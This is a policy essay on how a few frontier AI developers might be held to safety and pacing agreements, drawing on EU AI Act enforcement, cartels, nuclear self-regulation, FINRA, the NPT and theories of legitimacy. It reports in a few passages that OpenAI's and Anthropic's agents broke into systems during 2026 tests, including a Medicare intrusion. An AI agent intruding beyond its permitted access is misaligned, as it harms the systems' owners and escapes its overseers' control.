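The AI Office, part of the European Commission, has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Makers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, including cyberattacks and loss of human control (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

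Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes three powers that the Office can use in turn:

1. It can demand documents and information from a developer.
2. If these are insufficient, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts, with access that may extend to the source code.
3. It can require the developer to comply or to reduce a serious risk. In the extreme case it can make the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

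Under *Article 101* on the European Commission's AI Act website, developers face fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if they break the rules, withhold information, refuse access to a model or ignore a required measure.

A fine of 3% would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company, according to Christoph. For a fast-growing developer, the fine can be small relative to current sales because the law uses turnover from the preceding financial year. Anthropic's annualised revenue was $9 billion at the start of 2026, so a fine imposed that year could hardly exceed $270 million. By August, Anthropic was taking in that much in about a day and a half. A fine in 2027 would be based on 2026's much higher revenue.

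The Commission's more serious threat is to force a model off the market. That would also hurt Europeans, who would lose the model, and it might provoke the American government to retaliate. The Commission therefore has good reason to save this step for a real danger.

#### The cases against OpenAI and Anthropic

The first test concerns the summer's break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests in October (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. On 9 October the Act's panel of 60 independent experts held a special meeting on loss of control and on AI that improves itself, according to the European Commission.

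Stanciuc reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) that formal investigations could open in December 2026 or be delayed until January. The Commission said it had so far only requested information and was still assessing the replies.

The cases may depend on an exemption for research. Both incidents happened during tests, which some lawyers argue the Act doesn't cover. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If the lawyers are right, the EU can regulate a finished model but not the experiments in which it first becomes dangerous. That would be a large gap, because a pacing agreement mostly concerns what happens before release.

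The Office is also small. In June, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Enforcement is likely to be slow, judging by the EU's law on large online platforms. Christoph notes that the Commission opened a case against X within months of that law taking effect but fined no one in the first year. By the time a similar case against an AI developer ended, the model in question would probably be obsolete.

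### What citizens object to

Citizens can resist too, including Americans, who at least elect the government that oversees the developers. Polls suggest that many of them want more control over AI than they are getting. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal poll in which 57% of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation and 63% favoured a pause in AI development and data-centre construction to allow time for safeguards. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 86% said they would support independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development".

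Austin gives neither the sample sizes nor the full questions, so small differences between the figures mean little. The question about a pause combined AI development with data-centre construction, so people could answer yes because they feared superintelligence or because they feared higher electricity bills. The Quinnipiac question is better evidence of opposition to the developers' power, because it asked about independent standards and mentioned a downside. But it is easy to accept a slowdown in a poll, because respondents don't have to wait for a medicine or lose a job as a result of their answer.

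In November 2026, some Americans could vote on data centres in local ballots. Opponents of the projects complain of utility bills, water use and air pollution.

These are mostly objections to local effects. A developer could meet many of them by paying for a power station or building in another county, without giving up any control over its safety rules. Votes against data centres could help the leading developers by making it harder for a newcomer to build. If such votes spread, though, they would slow the growth in computing power for everybody, a crude form of pacing that no company had to agree to. Developers might respond by building more abroad, which would give host governments some of the leverage that American towns had given up.

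State attorneys general have sued OpenAI over a different kind of harm. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence.

The lawsuits challenge a company's power to decide for itself when a product is safe enough to sell. They don't address how few companies make such decisions, and they wouldn't cover a secret training run. They help a safety agreement mainly by making carelessness expensive even if Congress doesn't act.

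American voters who want a slowdown also face opposition from their own president. Austin recounts that before the White House Accord, Trump threatened developers with the government's "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" if they tried to slow down. Citizens of excluded states have even less influence over the US government, but Europeans can report suspected violations through the AI Office's complaint tool. People who work with developers can report them securely through a separate whistleblower tool.

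### When resistance strengthens an agreement

Outsiders can make a safety agreement easier to keep by punishing cheating, or harder to keep by punishing restraint. In the earlier example, a developer earns 4 per period by cooperating, 7 in the period when it cheats and 2 per period afterwards. It keeps the agreement if its discount factor is at least 0.60.

Suppose that foreign customers switch to a Chinese model whenever the American developers slow down, and that keeping the agreement then earns only 3. The threshold rises to

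(7 − 3) / (7 − 2) = 0.80

so a developer has to be much more patient. Now suppose instead that the customers stay, but a foreign regulator has a 50% chance of catching a cheat and fining it 4. Cheating earns 7 − (0.5 × 4) = 5 on average in the first period, and the threshold falls to

(5 − 4) / (5 − 2) = 0.33

The regulator may dislike the American companies as much as the customers do, yet it makes their agreement more stable.

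European enforcement can penalize broken promises about testing, security and risk assessment, for which the Standards Authority and the White House Accord have no stated penalties. It doesn't yet do so for pacing, because the Act sets no limit on how fast a developer may advance. A company could secretly exceed an agreed limit and still comply with European law.

The Commission could narrow the gap by making developers' commitments legally binding. Christoph explains that it can do this when a developer, in talks with the AI Office, offers commitments to reduce a serious risk. OpenAI might, for example, promise to admit embedded evaluators and to delay training a model until it has fixed the flaws they find. Once that promise was binding, the Commission could fine OpenAI for breaking it rather than rely on the company's goodwill. It could seek the same commitment from Google and Anthropic,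 so that no company had to act before the others.

Enforcement could also backfire. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed the summer's incidents themselves. If the Commission fines companies mainly for accidents they have reported, other developers will report less, and evaluators and rivals will lose the information that an agreement depends on. Penalizing concealment more heavily than reported accidents would encourage disclosure. The law already allows fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, so the Commission can start by applying this approach to its requests to OpenAI and Anthropic.

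## What happened when small groups governed other industries and nuclear weapons?

Price-fixing cartels face the same two dangers as AI developers that agree on safety: a member may cheat, or an outsider may take business from the whole group. Economists have studied more than a thousand of these cartels, enough to give some idea of which does more damage.

### How long cartels last and what ends them

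*What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) reviews research on private cartels, excluding state-run ones such as OPEC. The statistical studies it compares each covered between 23 and 1,348 cartels, some dating from the nineteenth century and others prosecuted by American or European authorities in the 1990s. The paper also assembles case studies of 19 industries, including diamonds, sugar and ocean shipping, which formed 50 cartels in total.

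The average cartel lasted between 3.7 and 10 years, depending on the statistical study, and typically about five. But many cartels fell apart within a year, and others lasted for decades. The makers of aluminium phosphide, a pesticide, kept prices up only from January to November 1990, because one major producer refused to cooperate. The De Beers diamond cartel lasted a hundred years before its first breakdown.

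Neither kind of research used a random sample. Many of the cartels in the statistical studies were ones that prosecutors chose to pursue, and historians prefer cartels that left good records. Both kinds of research probably missed many attempts that failed immediately, but they may also have missed the cartels that were best at staying secret.

Five years would be plenty of time for a pacing agreement, since Amodei expected even one or two extra years to reduce the risk greatly. An agreement that collapsed within a year, as many cartels did, would achieve much less.

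The studies differ on what ends cartels. These are the shares of breakdowns attributed to trouble among members and to outside competition in four statistical samples. They leave out wars, antitrust cases and other causes, and Griffin counted some cartels under more than one cause.

| Sample | Cheating and disagreement | New competitors and substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Eckbo, 23 cartels | 44% | 26% |
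| Eckbo, 29 cartels | 59% | 41% |
| Griffin, 54 cartels | 33% | 33% |
| Suslow, 71 cartels | 24% | 16% |

In the case studies, by contrast, new competitors were the most common cause, ending just over a third of the cartels. Failed bargaining ended about a quarter, and cheating fewer than a tenth.

Much of the conflict between the statistical studies and the case studies comes from how they categorize causes. The statistical studies group secret cheating with open quarrels over market shares. If the two causes are also combined in the case studies, they account for about a third of the breakdowns, roughly the same share as new competitors. So trouble inside the group is about as dangerous as trouble from outside, but most of the internal trouble is open disagreement.

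Cheating may have been rare because the successful cartels worked to prevent it. The Sugar Institute, an association of American refiners, acted as a kind of court where an accused company could prove its innocence. Bromine producers usually settled violations with a payment between companies instead of a price war. Their agreement still depended on the threat of retaliation. When war stopped German producers from exporting, the American company Dow began selling in the regions it had promised to leave to them.

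*Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2011), a later study of international cartels, found that cartels with a plan for handling changes in demand were much less likely to break up, while those that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to break up. The retaliation may have been a symptom of instability, since a stable cartel seldom needs to punish anyone. But the finding about plans is useful for AI developers, who could agree in advance on what to do if one of them finds a much cheaper training method or a Chinese model takes the lead.

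Cartels also had to keep newcomers out. American salt producers tried many times in the nineteenth century to fix prices, but each attempt collapsed within a year or two because it was too easy to start making salt. Shipping cartels had more success against small rivals. A typical price war against a small rival lasted three months and halved prices on the rival's routes.

The threat from newcomers grows over time because they take time to respond to high prices. In one study of American export cartels, a cartel was 28% to 48% more likely to dissolve in its tenth year than in its fifth. New technology ended four of the 54 cartels Griffin studied, including one in zinc. AI methods change far faster than methods of producing zinc, so a safety agreement among developers will probably face a serious outside competitor sooner than most cartels did.

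### Nuclear power: inspections with a regulator behind them

Unlike cartel members, who cooperate to raise profits, American nuclear utilities have cooperated for more than 40 years to prevent accidents. Most people who have studied the arrangement consider it a success.

The nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. They feared that one more accident at any plant would turn the public against all of them. Rees's book on how the industry then changed, *Hostages of Each Other*, takes its title from this shared fear.

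The Oil Spill Commission, which investigated the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster for the US president, described INPO's methods in detail because it wanted something similar for offshore drilling. About 20 inspectors visit each plant every two years. A third of them are permanent inspectors, a third are on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest come from other utilities for that one inspection. They prepare for two weeks, then spend two weeks at the plant. There they review maintenance, training and management, and watch operators handle emergencies in a simulator.

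INPO then grades the plant from 1, the best, to 5, which triggers a shutdown. Once a year, INPO's president gathers the utilities' chief executives in a private room and reveals every plant's grade. An executive whose plant received a 4 must explain why on the spot. At dinner, in front of a larger audience, INPO praises only the plants that received a 1.

Poor grades bring higher insurance premiums as well as embarrassment, because the industry's mutual insurance company sees the grades and charges well-run plants less. A utility that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had equally good oversight, and would risk losing its coverage. INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) also describes what happens if a utility ignores INPO's findings. INPO's chief executive first takes the matter to the utility's chief executive, then to the utility's board, and can finally suspend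 the utility's membership. By 2007 INPO had never needed to suspend a member.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency, also backs INPO. In the 1980s INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where some employees were sleeping on the job. The NRC ordered the plant to shut down. When the owner proposed a plan for reopening, a panel that INPO had convened condemned the plan, and several top executives lost their jobs.

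In its first 15 years, INPO persuaded some companies to close plants temporarily or delay opening them until they had solved specific safety problems, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. This is the closest precedent for a pause in AI development, though each delay affected one plant and gave no rival a chance to pull ahead.

Safety improved a great deal. According to INPO's own figures, the typical plant had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year in the early 1980s, but by 2007 most had none, and workers' radiation doses and accident rates had fallen by a factor of seven. Nobody knows how much of this improvement would have happened without INPO, because the NRC was also demanding changes.

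The system has failed at least once. In February 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that corrosive fluid had eaten a hole the size of a football in the reactor vessel's steel. According to SEJ's *U.S. Nuclear Regulator Lets Industry Write Rules*, NRC inspectors had prepared an order the previous autumn to shut the plant for inspection, but senior officials held it back, partly to spare the owner the cost. INPO's regular visits had not prevented the damage either, and a second set of inspectors adds less protection when both are reluctant to close a plant.

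Regulation also protected nuclear utilities from competition for most of INPO's early history, so a utility in Ohio lost no customers by helping one in Georgia. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google compete for the same customers, and a safety technique that one shares might help another release a better product.

New reactor companies, many of them founded by Silicon Valley entrepreneurs, are now testing the arrangement. Only one of the nine companies in a government programme for new reactors had joined INPO's programme for suppliers by April, according to *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026). Some hope to join later, but one said it was too early to commit. The NRC plans fewer inspections, partly because its chairman considers the industry's safety culture strong. INPO's success has thus given the government a reason to step back just as companies outside INPO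 are preparing to run reactors.

### Chemicals: a code without penalties

The chemical industry tried to regulate itself with much weaker tools. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the public came to distrust the whole industry. Its main American trade association launched a programme called Responsible Care in October 1989 and required every member to adopt it. The codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no targets for pollution, and each company assessed its own progress.

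King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme worked, using the toxic emissions reports that American factories must send to the Environmental Protection Agency. Their data covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, so they could compare the years before and after the programme began.

1. They weighted each of 246 chemicals by how toxic it is. A pound of the most dangerous counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol.
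2. They estimated how much a facility of a given size and line of business would normally emit in a given year.
3. They subtracted this estimate from the facility's actual emissions, and averaged the results for each company.
4. They compared how quickly members and non-members improved from one year to the next.

Members were dirtier than similar companies when the programme began, and they improved more slowly afterwards. The difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox used a stricter method that looked only at changes within each company. These results are good evidence that membership did not speed up improvement, but only weak evidence that it slowed it. The study measured routine emissions, not accidents, so the programme may still have prevented some accidents.

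The whole industry's emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period. If there had been no non-members to compare members with, the association could have credited Responsible Care with that improvement. If serious AI incidents decline after the leading developers adopt common standards, researchers will have trouble telling whether the standards were responsible, because there are too few other frontier developers to compare them with.

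King and Lenox suspected that some companies joined to hide among better ones. Nobody outside a company checked its claims, and the association had never expelled a member for failing to follow the codes. By 2002, however, the programme also included compulsory security measures with outside verification, as an industry spokesman told The Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002).

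### FINRA: a private body with the law behind it

FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, is the model for the planned Standards Authority. It has much stronger powers than INPO or the chemical association because membership is compulsory. Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2024) describes it as a private company that receives no government money. It writes rules of conduct, checks whether firms follow them and runs the exams that brokers must pass, according to Carlton Fields' *FINRA’s Sky Isn’t Falling (Just Yet)*. It can also fine firms and expel them.

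The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA and can overturn its decisions. A recent lawsuit made that supervision more important. In 2022, FINRA fined the brokerage firm Alpine Securities $2.3 million and ordered its expulsion for allegedly charging customers unreasonable fees. Alpine argued that the Constitution does not allow a private company to hold such power. According to Carlton Fields' *Piecing Alpine Together*, an appeals court ruled in November 2024 that FINRA could not expel the firm until the SEC had fully reviewed the decision or the deadline to request a review had passed. One of the three judges would have ruled much more broadly against FINRA.

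A lower court later decided seven of the eight remaining claims in FINRA's favour, partly because it found the SEC's oversight sufficient, according to AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine’s Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority*. Alpine plans to appeal. So far, the judges have let FINRA keep its powers because a public agency, the SEC, makes the final decisions.

Critics on the right and the left want more of this power in public hands. *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (Washington Examiner, 2026) recalls an earlier article in the same conservative publication that called bodies like FINRA an "administrative state inside the administrative state" and called for abolishing them. The newer article still supports such a body for AI, because ordinary rule-making is too slow. *Financial Crises Teach Us ...* (Steele, 2026) would give self-regulators a narrow role, with democratic oversight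 taking the lead.

Steele has some evidence from Wall Street. In 2004 the SEC let the largest investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. According to the Oil Spill Commission, Bear Stearns and others then failed to assess the danger of a sharp fall in house prices. The SEC's chairman ended the programme in 2008 and called it "fundamentally flawed".

| | INPO | Responsible Care in the 1990s | FINRA |
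|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks a member? | INPO and engineers from other utilities | The member itself | FINRA |
| Can a company stay out? | Yes, but it might lose its insurance | Yes, by leaving the trade association | No, if it wants to trade securities |
| Which agency backs it? | The NRC | None | The SEC |
| What is the heaviest penalty? | Suspension, unused by 2007 | Expulsion, unused by 2000 | Expulsion from the industry |

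Without a public supervisor, the AI companies' plan would resemble Responsible Care more than FINRA, apart from its outside auditors. According to an article in Lawfare, the proposals that made FINRA a popular model in 2026 called for federal supervision. Fortune (2026) noted that the SEC, which regulates finance, is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to a self-regulator. Congress would therefore probably have to act before expulsion by an AI standards body could have the same effect as expulsion by FINRA.

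Insurance could supply some of the missing pressure, as it does for INPO. But in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) doubts that a suitable insurer for AI catastrophes will appear on its own, and argues that the government would have to require developers to buy coverage.

### The unequal nuclear bargain

None of these bodies tried to stop foreign governments from acquiring a technology. The United States and a few other powers have tried to do that with nuclear weapons since 1946, so that effort is the closest precedent for a few countries restraining the rest.

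The first attempt to control nuclear weapons internationally came in June 1946, when only the United States had the bomb. Its delegate, Bernard Baruch, proposed that an international authority own or manage every facility that could produce material for one. No country would be able to veto the punishment of a violator, and the United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted a ban and the destruction of existing bombs first, and controls afterwards. It also expected the United States and friendly countries to dominate the authority. Neither side would accept a period in which it had to trust the other, and the Baruch Plan failed at the United Nations. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

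The attempt that succeeded, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, was openly unequal. It came into force in 1970 and recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. These states qualify because they had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. Every other member promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency.

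In return, the treaty includes two promises to the states without weapons. Article IV confirms their right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to sharing equipment and knowledge for it. Article VI commits all members to negotiate in good faith to end the arms race and to disarm. A country could benefit from Article IV as soon as it had its first reactor, but Article VI has no deadline, and all five nuclear-weapon states still have their weapons more than half a century later.

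India refused to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which would have recognised China's weapons but forbidden India's. India had lost a border war with China in 1962, and China tested a bomb two years later. Indian governments called the treaty discriminatory, and Jaswant Singh, who became foreign minister in 1998, called it "nuclear apartheid". In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

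The main exporters of nuclear technology responded by forming another small club, which became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Seven of them, including the United States and the Soviet Union, began meeting in 1975 to agree on limits to what they would sell. The cooperation between enemies was impressive, but many developing countries thought the limits took back part of what Article IV had promised them. India tested again in 1998, and Pakistan followed within weeks. In 2008, at American urging, the suppliers agreed to let India buy civilian nuclear technology even though it still had not signed the treaty. A government that had given up weapons in exchange for the same technology could reasonably feel cheated.

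North Korea joined the treaty in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The treaty allows any member to leave with three months' notice if it believes extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. A state can therefore prepare for a bomb while a member and leave shortly before building one.

Other states expressed their frustration by writing their own treaty, a complete ban on nuclear weapons that 122 governments voted to adopt at the UN in 2017. None of the nuclear-armed states has joined it, so it has not removed any warheads. But its supporters stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept obeying its unequal rules while campaigning for the same rules for every state.

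### Did inequality weaken the nuclear order?

In March 1963, when four countries had tested nuclear weapons, President Kennedy warned that 15, 20 or 25 might have them in the 1970s. Nine countries have them today: the five that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises, plus India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs but dismantled them and joined the treaty in 1991.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty strongly supports the view that a few powers can restrain the rest. Almost every other country agreed to forgo nuclear weapons while five states kept theirs, and most have complied for decades. In 1995 the members extended the treaty indefinitely. If nuclear states can keep that much privilege, a few AI developers might be able to keep theirs.

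The treaty doesn't deserve all the credit. Kennedy's figure was a warning meant to win support for a ban on nuclear tests, not a careful prediction. West Germany and Japan had American protection. Taiwan and South Korea gave up secret work on nuclear weapons in the 1970s largely because Washington pressed them to. Many other countries could not have afforded a bomb or had no use for one.

Countries without nuclear weapons also benefited because the treaty restrained their neighbours. Brazil, for example, could accept inspections more easily if Argentina did too. An agreement among AI companies would not restrain neighbouring countries in this way, so it would not reassure Pakistan about India.

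The opposite reading is that a rule can fail where it matters most even when nearly every government accepts it. India objected to the treaty's inequality from the beginning and built a bomb, and Pakistan then built one because India had. The four nuclear-armed states outside the treaty have about a fifth of the world's people.

Inequality was rarely the only motive, though. India feared China, Israel feared its neighbours and North Korea feared the United States, so all three might have wanted a bomb even under a fairer treaty. India is the best evidence that exclusion itself drives countries away from a treaty, but even its pride is hard to separate from its fear. The evidence suggests that most states will tolerate an unequal order that makes them safer, but a large country with a dangerous rival and the means to build its own weapons may not, and India fits that description in AI too.

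### Where AI differs from nuclear weapons

Governments own nuclear weapons, but private companies own the leading AI models. This makes restraint easier at home, because the US government can fine a company or forbid it to sell a product, but it makes international promises harder to keep. A government that signs an AI agreement has to control companies that may have reasons to evade the agreement, and other governments may suspect that it is making little effort to control them.

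Software is also much easier to copy than a bomb. Anyone who wants a nuclear weapon needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which takes large plants and usually years to produce. A thief could copy a model's weights in hours, and millions of people can download an open-weight model. The Nuclear Suppliers Group could delay a country for decades by refusing to sell it equipment, but keeping a model secret may delay other countries by only a few months. This is a strong argument against any plan to contain AI by denying it to outsiders, unless the plan also denies them the chips needed to train and run it.

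AI's commercial value makes restraint harder than it was with nuclear weapons. A developer that pauses may lose billions of dollars in sales, and an excluded country may lose better medicine and higher productivity. The same value gives the leaders more to offer in return. Under Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, exporters had to worry that a reactor or a training course would help someone build a bomb. An AI company can let a foreign hospital use a model over the internet without handing over the model. The hospital's government would still have to trust the company and the US government not to cut off access.

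Cheating is harder to detect with AI than with nuclear weapons. Seismometers in other countries can record an underground nuclear test, and inspectors can weigh uranium to check whether any is missing. From outside, a data centre training a forbidden model looks much like one answering customers' questions.

Chips partly make up for this. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, found that each good controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in AI chip production depend on one to three companies. Inspectors could therefore track advanced chips from the factory more easily than many kinds of nuclear equipment. Belfield warns that this advantage would matter much less if developers found ways to build powerful models with far less computing power, or to spread training over many small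 sites.

AI has also not had a disaster like the ones that made governments and industries change. Hiroshima and Nagasaki came before the Baruch Plan, Three Mile Island before INPO, and Bhopal before Responsible Care. The incidents of 2026 frightened many people in the industry but killed nobody. Developers and governments therefore have to agree on restraint with weaker evidence of the danger, but they can still do so before anyone dies.

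## Can rule by a few developers be legitimate?

The countries that wrote the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons thought the Non-Proliferation Treaty was unfair, but they kept obeying it. Whether anyone is similarly obliged to obey safety rules they consider unfair, if Anthropic, OpenAI and Google write them, depends on whether those companies have, or could acquire, a right to make such rules.

### Having a right to rule and seeming to have one

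In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), Buchanan and Keohane distinguish normative legitimacy, the right to rule, from sociological legitimacy, the widespread belief that an institution has that right. They define ruling as issuing rules and using penalties or rewards to get others to follow them.

Legitimacy can mean having the right to rule or being believed to have it, and an institution can have one without the other. An election commission that counts every vote honestly has the right to declare a winner, even if the losing candidate persuades half the country that it cheated. If it secretly changed the totals, it would lack that right even if everyone trusted it. Likewise, a popular AI standards body could be hiding its members' accidents, and people could hate a careful one because its members are rich.

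A right to rule gives people a reason to comply that doesn't depend on whether they like a particular rule. Someone who agrees to a club's rules on joining has such a reason even when one of them seems silly. Outsiders may have only a reason not to interfere while others comply. Under a safety agreement among developers, an excluded state would mainly need to avoid interfering. If the agreement is legitimate, India, for example, has a reason not to let a cheating developer secretly rent chips there.

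An institution can also be legitimate without being perfectly just. People disagree about what is just, so if everyone supported only the institutions they considered perfectly just, no institution would get enough support to work. Critics of a legitimate but flawed institution should try to reform it before trying to destroy it.

### Buchanan and Keohane's standard, applied to the developers

Buchanan and Keohane developed their standard with intergovernmental bodies in mind, such as the World Trade Organization (WTO). But Bernstein (2015) notes in *Legitimacy in intergovernmental and non-state global governance* that private and mixed rule-makers raise similar concerns. Keohane also later adapted the standard to places with neither a strong government nor a genuine democratic public. The standard is therefore a reasonable test for the planned Standards Authority.

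The first condition is consent. Buchanan and Keohane presume that an institution is illegitimate unless it has the continuing consent of democratic states that respect their citizens' rights. They don't require the consent of every state, because that would give tyrannies a veto, or worldwide democracy, because there is no global public that could run one. But the consent of democratic states alone isn't sufficient, since a poor country may join the WTO only because staying out would ruin its trade.

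The Standards Authority doesn't meet this condition, because its founders plan to operate without government oversight. The White House Accord does slightly better, since an elected president signed it. But Congress didn't vote on it, and nobody consulted India, Brazil or the European Union.

The next requirement is minimal moral acceptability, which means that the institution must not persist in serious injustices, above all violations of basic human rights such as physical security. Rules about testing and reporting easily meet this standard. A pause that delays a cure probably meets it too, because an institution doesn't owe people something merely because it could provide it.

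A more serious problem is what the rules permit. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who tests Anthropic's methods for making AI behave as intended, puts the risk that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. If that estimate is even roughly right, a standards body that approved such AI development would be endorsing a grave threat to people who never accepted it.

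The third condition, comparative benefit, requires an institution to provide something that people couldn't otherwise get. Its legitimacy is in doubt if a feasible alternative would do much better and switching to it wouldn't be too disruptive or expensive. Shared safety tests are better than none, but whether they are better than public regulation depends on what governments are willing to do.

An institution has integrity when its conduct roughly matches its promises. In the 1990s the International Monetary Fund enforced its lending conditions less strictly on countries with powerful patrons. A standards body that depends on three developers for money could be similarly lenient toward them. The Authority has no record yet, and its founders' records are mixed. After OpenAI disclosed its agents' break-ins, Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its own test transcripts and reported the intrusions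 it found. OpenAI left the Medicare intrusion off its published list.

An institution must also be accountable, which requires standards, information about whether it meets them, and someone who can penalize it for failing. It matters who holds that power. The World Bank was for a long time very accountable, but to its biggest donors. The Accord has a similar defect. Its auditors report to a committee of the company's own board, so the company's directors will learn whether the controls work, but officials in countries such as Australia may not.

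Buchanan and Keohane also want outsiders to be able to challenge the terms of accountability, including who gets to judge. The institution must therefore give public reasons for controversial decisions and enough information for independent groups to dispute them. If it keeps refusing to provide these, outsiders may presume it illegitimate, just as a buyer may presume the worst of a used car when the seller won't let a mechanic look at it. A developer has a good reason to conceal an unrepaired software flaw, but that reason doesn't justify concealing how many incidents the developer has had.

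By this standard the Authority's claim to rule is weak. In April, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) similarly rated the developers' earlier voluntary commitments "failing" on both legitimacy and accountability, though it acknowledged that the companies had invested more in safety than any law required. Anthropic has since accepted embedded evaluators, which improves its accountability but doesn't give it anyone's consent.

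### Good results, a fair say and freedom from domination

The political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished between output legitimacy, which a government earns by solving people's problems, and input legitimacy, which comes from people's influence over its decisions. The developers could plausibly offer output legitimacy. If three companies quietly prevented a disaster that would have killed millions, people would benefit enormously even though the companies had consulted nobody.

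Erman and Furendal object in *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies* that judging governance only by its results treats it as carrying out an agenda that somebody has already set. OpenAI's proposal to limit how far AI may exceed human ability illustrates the problem, because someone must first choose the limit. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman call for "deliberate choices about the kind of world we want to build". Engineers can measure whether a model has passed a limit, but measurement can't settle how much risk of losing control is worth accepting to cure a disease sooner, and executives have no special expertise on that question.

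In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) notes that the public questioned why a handful of social media firms should control online speech, even though their platforms gave far more people a way to speak and organise. Meta set up an Oversight Board, which issues reasoned decisions much as a court does. Abiri accepts that such procedures can make decisions less arbitrary, but argues that they can't justify Meta having that power. A well-run Standards Authority would face the same objection.

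#### Everyone affected should have a say

According to the all-affected principle, a decision is democratic only if the people it affects have a direct or indirect say in it. Erman and Furendal apply this to AI and conclude that the people AI affects should choose the goals of its governance together, on equal terms. Taken literally, this would give Indians as a group over four times as much say as Americans in how fast Anthropic trains its models, since India has about 18% of the world's people and the United States about 4%.

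The principle is hard to apply because different decisions affect different people. A change to a chatbot's tone affects its users, while a training run that could end in a loss of control affects everybody. Masley, in *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, finds some complaints about "undemocratic" AI ominous, but shares the worry about huge risks that citizens never agreed to. A free society doesn't require a company to get voters' approval before selling a better spreadsheet. The case for giving people worldwide a say is much stronger when a mistake could kill people worldwide, and pacing concerns decisions of that kind.

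Public input must also be able to change developers' decisions. Anthropic and a nonprofit once asked about 1,000 Americans to help revise the principles that guide Anthropic's Claude models, but did not ask them whether the company should build those models. Abiri (2026), in *Corporations Constitute Intelligence*, sees this as proof that democratic input is possible and would lead to different principles. Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, calls such exercises little more than market research, because the company decides whether to use the answers.

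#### Kind rulers

The philosopher Philip Pettit defines freedom as the absence of domination. A person is dominated when someone else can interfere in their life at will, even if that never happens. Pettit's classic example is a slave with a kindly master. Even if the master never gives a cruel order, the slave's good treatment depends entirely on the master's goodwill.

By this test, Washington already had too much power over Anthropic's foreign customers in May 2026, the month before it cut them off, because it could have done so then. Likewise, a developer dominates people who have no means of checking it, even if its decisions about safety are always wise. *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) describes the people who live with these companies' rules as having "no exit and no voice". This is only partly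 true of customers, who can switch to an open-weight model. But no one can escape the danger of a rogue agent by switching from Claude to another model.

Gifts of shares could make many people better off, but they don't solve the legitimacy problem, because the recipients would get no control over what the companies build. VandeHei and Allen report that Anthropic pledged 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund, a stake that would be worth $100 billion if the company were worth $2 trillion. Musk promised every American child a share of SpaceX.

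Pettit argues that people need a dependable way to challenge those in power and make them change course, but not a vote on every decision. Rosenbacke and colleagues similarly define control of AI as the ability to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, stop the system and reverse it. They write that at most developers today, an outsider can ask, warn or publish, but can't stop anything.

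Good results, a fair say and freedom from domination can come apart:

| | Good results? | A say for those affected? | Free from domination? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies pace wisely on their own | Yes | No | No |
| An American agency can overrule them | Perhaps | Only for Americans | Only for Americans |
| A majority at the United Nations abolishes all limits | No, if the danger is great | Yes, through governments | Not for those it outvotes |

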